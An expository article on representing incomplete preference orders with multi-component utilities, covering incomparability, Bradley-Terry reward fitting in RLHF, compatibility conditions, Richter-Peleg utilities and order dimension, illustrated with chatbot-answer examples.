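# Representing a partial preference order by a utility with several components

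## Preferences, incomparability and learning from feedback

A preference order records which outcomes a person considers at least as good as which others. When the person can compare every pair in a finite collection, one number per outcome can represent the whole order, with higher numbers for better outcomes. But people often can't compare every pair, and a single score can't represent this because any two numbers are either equal or ranked. Economists and computer scientists instead give each outcome a list of numbers and compare the lists entry by entry. A function that assigns these lists is a *vector-valued utility*, and the entries are its *components*. The topic matters in machine learning because developers train AI systems, including language models, by fitting scores to human comparisons and then optimising the system against those scores.

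Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died of a stroke last month, and asks whether daily aspirin would have saved him. One answer sets out the medical evidence correctly and rather coldly. Another consoles her but blurs the evidence. A rater comparing the two may be unable to rank either above the other, because the first is more accurate, the second is kinder, and she has no fixed rate for trading accuracy against kindness.

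There is some evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five language models on conversations rewritten in a warmer tone. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average (though their abstract gives 10 to 30 points), and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The cause is in dispute. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that used the same kind of conversations without changing their tone. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 0.74 to 0.65 both with and without the warm rewriting. But Ibrahim and colleagues had run a control with a cold tone and saw little or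 no loss of reliability. The dispute matters little for the rater's problem, which requires only that one answer be warmer and the other more accurate.

### Orders, ties and gaps

An *outcome* is whatever the person compares: here, an answer to a prompt. Write $x \preceq y$ for "$y$ is at least as good as $x$". This relation is a *preorder* if it is reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if $x \preceq y$ and $y \preceq z$, then $x \preceq z$). Any two outcomes $x$ and $y$ then stand in exactly one of four relations:

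- $y$ is strictly better: $x \preceq y$ holds and $y \preceq x$ does not.
- $x$ is strictly better: the reverse.
- They are *equally good*: both hold.
- They are *incomparable*: neither holds.

A preorder is a *partial order* if no two distinct outcomes are equally good. Any preorder becomes a partial order if we treat equally good outcomes as a single item. An order is *total* if it has no incomparable pairs; economists call this property completeness.

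Incomparability differs from a tie because it isn't transitive. Four answers to the question about aspirin show this. $A$ is the accurate one, $B$ is the kind one, $A^+$ is $A$ with one more correct and relevant fact, and $D$ is both wrong and cold. The rater puts $D$ below all the others and $A$ below $A^+$, but she can't rank $B$ against either $A$ or $A^+$. If $B$ were tied with both, transitivity would make $A$ tie with $A^+$, yet she prefers $A^+$. For the same reason, a single score can't represent incomparability by equal numbers. It would have to give $A$, $B$ and $A^+$ the same number, which would lose the rater's clear preference for $A^+$ over $A$.

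### The small-improvement test

A rater who prefers neither $A$ nor $B$ may consider them equally good or may be unable to compare them. As in the example, we can test this by asking her to compare $B$ with $A^+$, a slightly improved version of $A$. If $A$ and $B$ were equally good, $A^+$ would be better than $B$, because it is better than $A$. So if she still can't rank $A^+$ against $B$, then $A$ and $B$ were not tied. If she prefers $A^+$, the test is inconclusive, because $A$ and $B$ may have been tied, or they may have been incomparable and the improvement large enough to settle the comparison.

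*Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the test with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career is still not better than the musical one. Versions of the test for preferences, rather than values, are older. Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the test to the student who asked Sartre whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the fight would not settle the student's choice.

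Philosophers disagree about how much the test proves. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, and Gustafsson (2013) likewise objects that some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. On this view "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it may be neither true nor false that $A$ is better than $B$. Others hold that the rater merely doesn't know how the options compare. Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they can still stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls being "on a par", so she wouldn't call them incomparable. In order theory, "incomparable" means only that neither outcome is at least as good as the other, so the term also covers outcomes that are on a par.

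Most of this dispute doesn't affect the formal treatment. If the vagueness view is correct, there are several admissible ways to make "at least as good" precise, each of them a complete and transitive ranking. The comparisons on which all these rankings agree still form a preorder, generally one with gaps, which can be read as "determinately at least as good". The view that gaps are ignorance matters more in practice. If the rater would rank the answers after reading up on aspirin, it is probably better to give her the reading, since a utility with several components would only preserve her ignorance.

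### Comparing lists of numbers

In the *component-wise* order, one list of numbers is at least as high as another if it is at least as high in every entry, and strictly higher if it is also higher in at least one. Suppose the four answers have the pairs $D=(1,1)$, $A=(3,2)$, $A^+=(4,2)$ and $B=(2,4)$, with accuracy first and kindness second. Then $D$ is below the other three, $A$ is below $A^+$, and $B$ is incomparable to both $A$ and $A^+$ because it is lower in the first entry and higher in the second. These pairs reproduce the rater's order exactly. Adding the entries loses this order, because the sums are 2, 5, 6 and 6, which place $B$ above $A$ and level with $A^+$. Other weights can rank the answers differently, but any weighted sum ranks or ties the pairs that the rater left open.

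The components of the utility have to come from the agent's preferences, so an arbitrary list of measured qualities won't do. Wang points out that having several objectives is different from having incomparable options. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, although each bundle has more of one fruit. Comparing the fruit counts component by component can't distinguish her from a shopper who finds the bundles incomparable. A utility that represents the indifferent shopper has to give both bundles the same list of values, so the fruit counts can't serve as its components.

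### How systems learn from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that lead to high scores. At each stage the system is in some *state* and takes an *action*, and the next state depends on both and possibly on chance. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and it induces a probability distribution over trajectories. For a chatbot, the simplest description has a single stage in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action.

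Writing the score by hand is difficult, so *reinforcement learning from human feedback* fits one to people's judgments instead. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots, using people's comparisons of short segments of trajectories (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a version for language models. Developers first train a model to imitate good responses. Raters then choose between two responses to the same prompt. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model* that gives every response a number, and finally adjust the policy to produce responses with high numbers.

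The fitting step needs a link between numbers and choices, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y \text{ chosen over } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Developers choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

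In the last step the policy $\pi$ maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over responses is from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalize that distance. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves far from the old one can exploit the reward model's errors.

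The Bradley-Terry formula makes the strong assumption that a single function $r$ lies behind every choice, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states explicitly. Circular choices, raters who want different things, and incomparability all violate this assumption, but the data never show incomparability directly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) observes that the usual procedure forces the rater to pick an answer even when the two are incomparable to her. She may then pick at random and reverse herself next time, and the learning system treats her inconsistency as error.

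Suppose the rater compares each pair among $A$, $A^+$ and $B$ equally often, many times over. She picks $A^+$ over $A$ in 95% of trials and flips a coin whenever $B$ is involved. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.66 for $A^+$, 0 for $B$ and −0.66 for $A$. The model therefore predicts that $A^+$ beats $B$ 66% of the time, although she has no preference between them, and that $A^+$ beats $A$ only 79% of the time, although she firmly prefers $A^+$. If the earlier model gave the three answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy under these scores gives $A^+$ about 75%, $B$ 20% and $A$ 5%. The rater wants probability to move from $A$ to $A^+$, but none of her preferences supports making $A^+$ more likely than $B$.

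A rater who can't rank $A^+$ against $B$ has little ground for complaint when the system favours one of them. This seems largely right for a single choice, but less so over many prompts. $A^+$ ranked first because the data happened to contain two versions of the accurate answer. If the data had instead contained two versions of the kind answer, the better of those would have ranked first. So whether the policy consistently favours accuracy or kindness can depend on which variants the developers happened to sample.

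However, raters may choose at random for reasons other than incomparability. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people may answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. They add that one rater may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each of these raters could have a complete preference order, but their disagreement would look much like incomparability in the pooled data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also grant that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and for those the single-score model is probably adequate.

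### Starting from the order itself

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) faults utility representations for neglecting incommensurable values, and proposes aligning AI systems with normative standards suited to their social roles rather than with preferences. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, keep preferences but assume neither an underlying reward nor a probabilistic model of how the rater chooses. They start from a preorder over trajectories, in which some pairs may be incomparable. They then ask what the preorder alone implies about policies, how to turn it into a utility with as few extra assumptions as possible, and how to turn that utility into a reward.

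These questions correspond to three levels of description. At the level of *preference* there is only the order. Incomparable trajectories remain incomparable, and nobody has to decide how much better one trajectory is than another. But policies produce probability distributions over trajectories, and comparing distributions takes further work when there are no numbers to average.

At the level of *utility*, every trajectory gets a list of numbers. These lists can be averaged, and a standard criterion for a good policy is *Pareto-optimality*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every component and better in at least one. The numbers also give sizes to the differences between trajectories, which the rater never supplied. If the preference order has gaps, meaning pairs of trajectories that it leaves unranked, the utility needs more than one component. Drago and colleagues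 require the component-wise order of the lists to match the preference exactly, including gaps and ties. Finding the best policy remains intractable in general, because the utility may depend on the whole trajectory in an arbitrary way. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 stages, there can be $40^5$, or about 102 million, trajectories, each with its own list.

The third level is *additive reward*, also called Markovian reward. Each component assigns a number to every step (a state and an action at a given stage), and a trajectory's score is the sum of these numbers. The same example now needs only $10 \times 4 \times 5 = 200$ entries per component, and standard algorithms find an optimal policy efficiently. However, additive reward cannot express some preferences. For example, a user may want a robot to stick with whichever route it took first, without caring which one. This preference depends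 on how steps combine, so a sum over separate steps may not be able to express it.

When a chatbot gives one response to one prompt, the third step loses nothing, because the trajectory has only one stage and there is nothing to add up. Even then, two responses can be incomparable, as the aspirin answers were. Additivity causes losses in longer tasks, when the reward can't depend on earlier steps.

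The setting is idealised in ways that matter for feedback from real people. Drago and colleagues assume the preorder is known and free of noise, and leave learning it from samples to later work. They also assume transitivity, which excludes raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

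## What it means for a utility to be compatible with a preference

A utility is *compatible* with a preference if its numbers alone show, for every pair of options, which one is preferred, or whether the two are tied or left uncompared. Drago and colleagues define compatibility first for preferences that rank or tie every pair, and then for preferences in general.

### One number for a complete ranking

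Their Definition 4.1 covers total preorders. A function $u$ that gives each outcome one number is compatible if, for all outcomes $x$ and $y$,

$$x \preceq y \iff u(x) \le u(y).$$

The condition requires that $y$ be at least as good as $x$ if and only if $y$'s number is at least as high as $x$'s. So equally good outcomes get the same number, and a strictly better outcome gets a higher one.

With finitely many outcomes, one such function is the number $u(x)$ of outcomes strictly worse than $x$. If $x \preceq y$, everything worse than $x$ is also worse than $y$, so $u(x) \le u(y)$. If $x \preceq y$ fails, then $x$ is strictly better than $y$, because the order is total. The outcomes worse than $x$ then include $y$ and everything worse than $y$, so $u(x) > u(y)$.

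Infinite sets of outcomes are harder, and here Gérard Debreu's theorem from the 1950s applies. As Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, states it, a total preorder has a compatible utility exactly when some countable set $D$ of outcomes separates the strict preferences: whenever $y$ is strictly better than $x$, some $d$ in $D$ satisfies $x \preceq d \preceq y$. (A set is countable if one can list its members one after another, which is possible for the fractions but not for the real numbers.)

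The standard example that fails this test is a *lexicographic* order. Suppose every answer has a safety grade and a helpfulness grade, each of which can be any real number, and a rater compares helpfulness only when safety is equal. She can rank every pair. But a compatible $u$ would have to satisfy $u(s,0) < u(s,1)$ for every safety grade $s$, and a fraction lies between those two values. The intervals for different grades don't overlap, so each real number $s$ would require a different fraction, and there are fewer fractions than real numbers. Hack notes that even a countably infinite list of components is too short for this order.

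None of this affects Drago and colleagues, who assume finitely many states, actions and stages, and so have finitely many trajectories. There are also finitely many possible chatbot responses if their length is bounded.

### Several numbers for a ranking with gaps

Definition 4.2 allows the preorder to have incomparable pairs and gives each outcome a list of $m$ numbers. The utility $u = (u_1, \dots, u_m)$ is compatible if, for all $x$ and $y$,

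$$x \preceq y \iff u_i(x) \le u_i(y) \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Drago and colleagues take this condition from Ok's *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (2002). Economists call the condition a multi-utility representation. In *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, Candeal (2024) also traces interest in representations with finitely many components to Ok's paper.

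Suppose a patient asks a chatbot to summarise a letter from her hospital and then compares four summaries. Summary $a$ is complete and easy to read. Summary $b$ is complete but full of jargon, $c$ is easy to read but leaves out a side effect, and $d$ has both faults. She puts $a$ above the other three and $d$ below them, and she can't rank $b$ against $c$. Mathematicians call this order a diamond, because a diagram of it has $a$ at the top, $d$ at the bottom, and $b$ and $c$ side by side in between. The following utility is compatible with it:

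$$d=(0,0), \quad b=(1,0), \quad c=(0,1), \quad a=(1,1).$$

The definition mentions only "at least as good", but it settles what the components must do in each of the four possible cases.

| Relation | Requirement on the components | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ strictly better than $x$ | none is lower for $y$, at least one is higher | $x=d$, $y=b$ |
| $x$ strictly better than $y$ | none is lower for $x$, at least one is higher | $x=a$, $y=c$ |
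| equally good | all are equal | $b$ and a trivially reworded $b$, both $(1,0)$ |
| incomparable | at least one is higher for $x$ and at least one is higher for $y$ | $x=b$, $y=c$ |

The last row follows from applying the definition twice. Since $x \preceq y$ fails, some component $i$ has $u_i(x) > u_i(y)$. Since $y \preceq x$ also fails, some component $j$ has $u_j(y) > u_j(x)$. These components must be different, so for every incomparable pair, at least two components rank the alternatives in opposite orders.

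The size of the disagreement between components does not matter. The patient would still be unable to rank $b$ against $c = (0,1)$ if $b$ had the list $(1000, 0)$. This makes the definition demanding when someone has to estimate the components. If two summaries are equally good, small independent errors in their two components will make their lists unequal. Half of the time one summary will come out better in both components, and half of the time the two will look incomparable. Exact compatibility is therefore probably best understood as a standard for a preference that is already known.

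### Whether a compatible utility exists

When there are finitely many outcomes, a compatible utility always exists. A crude way to construct one is to define a component $u_z$ for each outcome $z$, with $u_z(x) = 1$ if $x$ is at least as good as $z$, and $u_z(x) = 0$ otherwise.

Suppose $x \preceq y$. If $x$ is at least as good as some $z$, then by transitivity so is $y$, so no component is lower at $y$ than at $x$. Conversely, suppose no component is lower at $y$ than at $x$. Since $x$ is at least as good as itself, $u_x$ equals 1 at $x$. It therefore also equals 1 at $y$, which means $x \preceq y$.

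The proof uses only reflexivity and transitivity. It gives one component per outcome, which is usually more than necessary. For the diamond it gives four, but $u_d$ is 1 everywhere and $u_a$ is redundant given $u_b$ and $u_c$. Dropping $u_a$ and $u_d$ leaves the pairs above.

Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, find that every preorder on an infinite set has a compatible utility if the number of components may also be infinite. However, Candeal gives an order on a countable set that no finite list of components can represent. Ok's earlier theorems, which also require some form of continuity, cover only preferences that are, in the abstract's words, "not too incomplete". Drago and colleagues describe Ok's result, together with that of Evren and Ok, as the extension of Debreu's theorem to partial preorders. That description is fair for finite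 sets, but it overstates the results for infinite sets if the utility may have only finitely many components.

### What a single score loses

Under the two-way condition, a single score can't represent incomparability. Any two options $x$ and $y$ satisfy $u(x) \le u(y)$ or $u(y) \le u(x)$, so $x \preceq y$ or $y \preceq x$, and no pair is incomparable.

In the diamond there are six pairs of summaries, and the patient ranks five of them. A single score can respect all five, but it has to do something with the sixth, $b$ against $c$. There are only three possibilities:

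| Score of $d$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ | Score of $a$ | Relation between $b$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | $b$ better |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | $c$ better |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | equally good |

Each row is compatible, in the sense of Definition 4.1, with a complete ranking that the patient doesn't hold. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether she ranked $b$ and $c$ herself or whether their ranking comes only from the scores.

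Economists have nevertheless found such scores useful, and they define them by a weaker, *one-way* condition:

$$x \preceq y \implies v(x) \le v(y), \qquad x \prec y \implies v(x) < v(y),$$

where $x \prec y$ means that $y$ is strictly better. The score has to respect every preference, but a higher score needn't reflect one. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of this kind for choices under uncertainty, modelled on that of von Neumann and Morgenstern. It needed some repair: in a correction published under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as it stood and held only under additional assumptions. Marcel Richter in 1966 and Bezalel Peleg in 1970 worked on one-way scores more generally, and a function that satisfies the two implications is now known as a *Richter-Peleg utility*.

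Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015) point out in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* that if the preference is total, a Richter-Peleg utility is compatible with it in both directions. So the two conditions differ only because of incomparable pairs.

The main argument for one-way scores is that they are good enough for choosing. If $x$ has the highest score among the available outcomes, none of the others is strictly better, since a strictly better outcome would have a higher score. Hack discusses a case from physics and statistics, in which one probability distribution is at least as uncertain as another if its largest probability is no larger, the sum of its two largest is no larger, and so on. The distributions $(2/3, 1/6, 1/6)$ and $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ are incomparable in this order, because the first has the larger top probability (2/3 against 1/2) and the second has the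 larger sum of its two largest (1 against 5/6). Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, nevertheless ranks the first as more uncertain, at about 1.25 bits against 1 bit. But entropy rises whenever uncertainty strictly increases in this order, so maximising it under a constraint gives a distribution that no other permitted distribution exceeds in uncertainty.

But maximizing a one-way score usually finds only some of the acceptable choices, and which ones it finds depends on the score. If $a$ is unavailable, $b$ and $c$ are both defensible, yet maximizing the first score in the table always selects $b$ and maximizing the second always selects $c$. With some natural scores, the choice also depends on which other outcomes are in the set. For example, counting how many outcomes each outcome is at least as good as gives a Richter-Peleg utility for any finite preorder. In the diamond,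 the counts are 1 for $d$, 2 for $b$ and $c$, and 4 for $a$. If the chatbot then produces a slightly worse variant of $b$ that the patient still ranks above $d$ but can't compare with $c$, the count for $b$ rises to 3 and $b$ overtakes $c$, although neither summary has changed.

The one-way condition seems more appropriate when the record of preferences is unfinished. Suppose nobody asked the patient about $b$ and $c$. The record then has the same gap as before, and a utility compatible with it will make the pair incomparable, though she might have ranked it at once. A one-way score also assigns the pair some relation, but the one-way condition doesn't require this relation to be hers. The two-way condition is safe only if a missing ranking means that she can't rank the pair. Drago and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the whole preorder is given.

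### Components that rise with every strict preference

Compatibility allows a component to give two outcomes the same value even when one is strictly better. In the diamond, $a$ is strictly better than $b$, but both have 1 in the first component. Someone who maximises that component alone may therefore choose $b$ even though $a$ is available.

A stronger condition rules this out. A *Richter-Peleg multi-utility* is a compatible utility in which every component is also a Richter-Peleg utility, so a strictly preferred outcome scores higher on all of them. If an outcome maximises any one component, then nothing available is strictly better. For this reason Alcantud and colleagues, following Evren, suggest reading each component as a possible "self" of the agent, with its own complete ranking.

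With finitely many outcomes the stronger condition costs no extra components. Take any compatible utility, let $f(x)$ be the sum of its components, and add a small multiple of $f$ to each of them:

$$w_i(x) = u_i(x) + \varepsilon f(x), \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

If $y$ is strictly better than $x$, then $f$ is higher at $y$ and no $u_i$ is lower, so every $w_i$ rises. The gaps survive if $\varepsilon$ is small enough that $\varepsilon$ times the largest difference in $f$ is below the smallest nonzero difference in any component. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the diamond becomes

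$$d=(0,0), \quad b=(1.1,\,0.1), \quad c=(0.1,\,1.1), \quad a=(1.2,\,1.2).$$

Alcantud and colleagues use the same idea to prove that a preorder has a Richter-Peleg multi-utility exactly when it has a single Richter-Peleg utility. However, their construction may need infinitely many components.

The stronger condition is much more restrictive when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose completeness and readability can each take any value from 0 to 1, and one summary is at least as good as another if it is at least as high on both. The two grades themselves are a compatible utility. Now suppose that finitely many continuous functions formed a Richter-Peleg multi-utility. The summary $(1, 0.5)$ is strictly better than $(0.5, 0.5)$, so every function is higher at $(1, 0.5)$. Because there are finitely many functions and they are continuous, they are all still higher at $(1,\, 0.5-\delta)$ for some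 small $\delta > 0$. The utility would then rank $(1,\, 0.5-\delta)$ above $(0.5, 0.5)$, but these two are incomparable because the first is more complete and the second is more readable. Alcantud and colleagues prove more generally that on a connected space (one that doesn't split into separate pieces), finitely many continuous functions can form a Richter-Peleg multi-utility only if the preference is total.

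Definition 4.2 doesn't require the stronger property, so optimising one component of a compatible utility alone can select an outcome that the rater considers strictly worse than an available alternative. A similar distinction arises for preferences over lotteries. Evren (2014) notes in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations* that the representation given by the best-known theorem typically includes some functions that don't respect strict preferences.

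### What a compatible utility leaves free

A utility completely determines its preference, because we compare two outcomes by comparing their lists. The resulting relation is reflexive and transitive whatever the lists are, so a rater with circular preferences has no compatible utility, however many components we allow.

In the other direction there is a great deal of freedom. Drago and colleagues mention that shifting a utility or rescaling it by positive factors keeps it compatible, so that infinitely many compatible utilities exist. In fact any strictly increasing transformation will do, and each component can have a different one, because such a transformation never changes which of two numbers is larger. Here is another compatible utility for the diamond, followed by the same utility with every entry cubed:

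$$d=(0,0), \quad c=(1,2), \quad b=(2,1), \quad a=(3,3);$$
$$d=(0,0), \quad c=(1,8), \quad b=(8,1), \quad a=(27,27).$$

In the first version, the first component goes up in equal steps of 1 from $d$ to $c$ to $b$ to $a$. In the second, the steps are 1, 7 and 19. Both versions represent the patient's preference perfectly, so we can't tell from the preference whether the improvement from $b$ to $a$ is as large as the one from $d$ to $c$ or nineteen times as large. Weighted sums and averages of the components do depend on these sizes.

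Even the ranking within a component is partly arbitrary. For a total preference with one number per outcome, any two compatible utilities order the outcomes identically and differ only by an increasing transformation. This is not true with several components. The utility $(0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1)$ gives $d$ and $c$ the same first component, whereas both versions above put $c$ ahead of $d$ there. No transformation of single components can turn a tie into a difference, so these utilities are not rescaled copies of each other. Nothing in the definition supports calling the first component "completeness" and the second "readability", and in larger orders the components may not correspond to any quality that the rater would recognise.

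Some common operations can change the order that a utility represents. Capping every entry at 1, as engineers sometimes do with rewards, turns $a=(3,3)$, $b=(2,1)$ and $c=(1,2)$ all into $(1,1)$, which erases the preference for $a$ over the other two. Mixing components can change the order too. If $b=(1,0)$ and $c=(0,1)$, replacing the first component with the sum of both leaves $b$ at $(1,0)$ but moves $c$ to $(1,1)$, so $c$ now ranks above $b$.

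Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, avoids choosing among compatible utilities by keeping all the order-preserving functions. For the diamond, these are the functions $f$ with $f(d) \le f(b)$, $f(d) \le f(c)$, $f(b) \le f(a)$ and $f(c) \le f(a)$. Sums and positive multiples of these functions also preserve the order, so the functions form a cone. Aryal proves that for finitely many outcomes, $x \preceq y$ holds exactly when every function in the cone gives $y$ at least as high a value as $x$. The cone therefore determines the preference without any arbitrary choice. But it has infinitely many members, so anyone who wants to compute with a utility has to pick a few of them, and two are enough for the diamond.

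## How many components a utility needs

The crude construction of a compatible utility gives every outcome its own component, but two were enough for the diamond of four summaries. The smallest number of components that suffices for a given preference is its *order dimension*, which Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined in 1941 using only rankings.

### Order dimension

A *linear extension* of a partial order is a complete ranking, without ties, that keeps every comparison in the order. The diamond has two. From worst to best, they are $d, c, b, a$ and $d, b, c, a$, and they differ only on $b$ and $c$, the pair the patient couldn't rank.

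A set of linear extensions is a *realizer* if the rankings they all agree on are exactly those in the partial order, so for every incomparable pair $x$ and $y$, at least one extension puts $x$ higher and at least one puts $y$ higher. Every finite order has a realizer, because the set of all its linear extensions is one. If $x$ and $y$ are incomparable, we can rank either one higher without creating a cycle, then continue adding rankings in the same way until every pair is ranked.

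The order dimension is the size of the smallest realizer. It is 2 for the diamond and 1 for any complete ranking. If a preorder contains equally good outcomes, we first merge them and then take the dimension of the resulting partial order.

### Why this is the smallest number of components

Drago, Mussi and Metelli prove that a preference with order dimension $D$ has a compatible utility with $D$ components and none with fewer (Theorem 4.1 of *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, a workshop version of their 2025 paper).

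A realizer with $D$ rankings gives a utility with $D$ components. Let $u_i(x)$ be the position of $x$ in the $i$-th ranking, counted from the bottom. Then $u_i(x) \le u_i(y)$ for every $i$ exactly when every ranking puts $y$ at or above $x$, which, by the definition of a realizer, means $x \preceq y$.

For the lower bound, suppose a compatible utility has $m$ components. According to the published proof, these components induce $m$ total orders, which form a realizer, so $m$ is at least $D$. But a component may tie outcomes that aren't equally good. For example, in the utility $d=(0,0)$, $b=(1,0)$, $c=(0,1)$, $a=(1,1)$, the first component ties $c$ and $d$. If we broke such ties arbitrarily, we might put $c$ below $d$, even though the patient prefers $c$ to $d$.

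Candeal supplies the missing step in the proof of a more general theorem. He builds a ranking $L_i$ from each component by comparing outcomes on $u_i$ first. If they tie there, he moves on to $u_{i+1}$, and so on up to $u_m$ and then round to $u_1$, until he reaches a component on which they differ. In the diamond, $L_1$ is $d, c, b, a$ and $L_2$ is $d, b, c, a$. The construction works for every compatible utility:

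- No ties remain, because two outcomes with identical lists are equally good, and we have already merged those.
- If $y$ is strictly better than $x$, no component is lower for $y$. The first component on which they differ is therefore higher for $y$, so every $L_i$ puts $y$ above $x$.
- If $x$ and $y$ are incomparable, some $u_i$ is higher for $x$ and some $u_j$ is higher for $y$. Then $L_i$ puts $x$ above $y$ and $L_j$ puts $y$ above $x$.

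So the $m$ rankings form a realizer, and $m$ is at least $D$. The cyclic sequence is convenient, but any sequence that uses all the remaining components would work. The theorem is correct as stated, and the gap in the published proof is small.

### Six answers that need three components

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about the dose, side effects and price of a medicine, and receives six answers. Each is correct about the topics it covers. Answers $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each cover a different single topic, and $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ each cover a different pair of topics. He considers one answer at least as good as another if it covers everything the other covers. So he ranks $x_1$ below $x_4$ and $x_5$, $x_2$ below $x_5$ and $x_6$, and $x_3$ below $x_4$ and $x_6$. The other nine pairs are incomparable.

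Candeal studies this order abstractly and gives a compatible utility with three components. The last column of the table shows a simpler one, with a 1 for each topic the answer covers.

| Answer | Topics covered | Candeal's utility | Dose, side effects, price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | dose | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| $x_2$ | side effects | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0) |
| $x_3$ | price | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
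| $x_4$ | dose, price | (5, 4, 2) | (1, 0, 1) |
| $x_5$ | dose, side effects | (4, 2, 4) | (1, 1, 0) |
| $x_6$ | side effects, price | (2, 5, 5) | (0, 1, 1) |

Each component of Candeal's utility gives positions, from 0 to 5, in one linear extension. The three linear extensions, from worst to best, are

$$x_3, x_2, x_6, x_1, x_5, x_4; \qquad x_2, x_1, x_5, x_3, x_4, x_6; \qquad x_3, x_1, x_4, x_2, x_5, x_6.$$

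For example, $x_1=(3,1,1)$ is lower than $x_4=(5,4,2)$ and $x_5=(4,2,4)$ in every component. It is higher than $x_6=(2,5,5)$ in the first component and lower in the other two, so $x_1$ and $x_6$ are incomparable, as they should be. The first component puts the three answers that mention the dose above the three that don't. The second does the same for price and the third for side effects.

Two components can't represent this order. Each answer on a single topic is incomparable to the longer answer that leaves that topic out, which gives the pairs $x_1$ and $x_6$, $x_2$ and $x_4$, and $x_3$ and $x_5$. In each pair, some component has to score the shorter answer higher. But no component can do this for two of the pairs. If a component $u$ had $u(x_1) > u(x_6)$ and $u(x_2) > u(x_4)$, then, since $x_2 \preceq x_6$ and $x_1 \preceq x_4$,

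$$u(x_1) > u(x_6) \ge u(x_2) > u(x_4) \ge u(x_1),$$

which is impossible. The same argument works for the other two combinations, so three pairs need three components.

### How large the number can get

With $n$ topics instead of three, the $n$ answers that cover a single topic and the $n$ answers that cover all topics but one form what order theorists call the *standard example*. The same argument shows that a utility for these $2n$ outcomes needs $n$ components.

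Tosio Hiraguti (often spelled Hiraguchi) proved in 1955 that an order on $N$ outcomes has dimension at most $N/2$, rounded down, if $N$ is at least 4. The bound can fail for smaller $N$, since two incomparable outcomes need two components. Kenneth Bogart and William Trotter described in 1973 which orders on $2n$ outcomes have dimension $n$. *Inequalities in dimension theory for posets* cites both results.

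A second bound uses the *width*, the largest number of outcomes that are all mutually incomparable. Drago and colleagues cite Robert Dilworth for the fact that the dimension never exceeds the width. Dilworth proved that one can divide a finite order of width $w$ into $w$ *chains*, which are sets whose members are all ranked against each other. For each chain $C$, let $u_C(x)$ be the number of members of $C$ that $x$ is at least as good as. These $w$ components form a compatible utility:

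- If $x \preceq y$, everything that $x$ is at least as good as, $y$ is too, so no component is lower for $y$.
- Conversely, suppose no component is lower for $y$, and let $C$ be the chain that contains $x$. The members of $C$ that $y$ is at least as good as are the lowest ones in the chain, and there are enough of them to reach up to $x$. So $x \preceq y$.

Which bound is lower depends on the shape of the order. If a hundred outcomes fall into three long chains, the width bound is 3 and Hiraguti's is 50. If all hundred are mutually incomparable, the width bound is 100 and Hiraguti's is still 50, although the dimension is only 2. Computing the exact dimension of a large order is hard in general, so these bounds can be useful.

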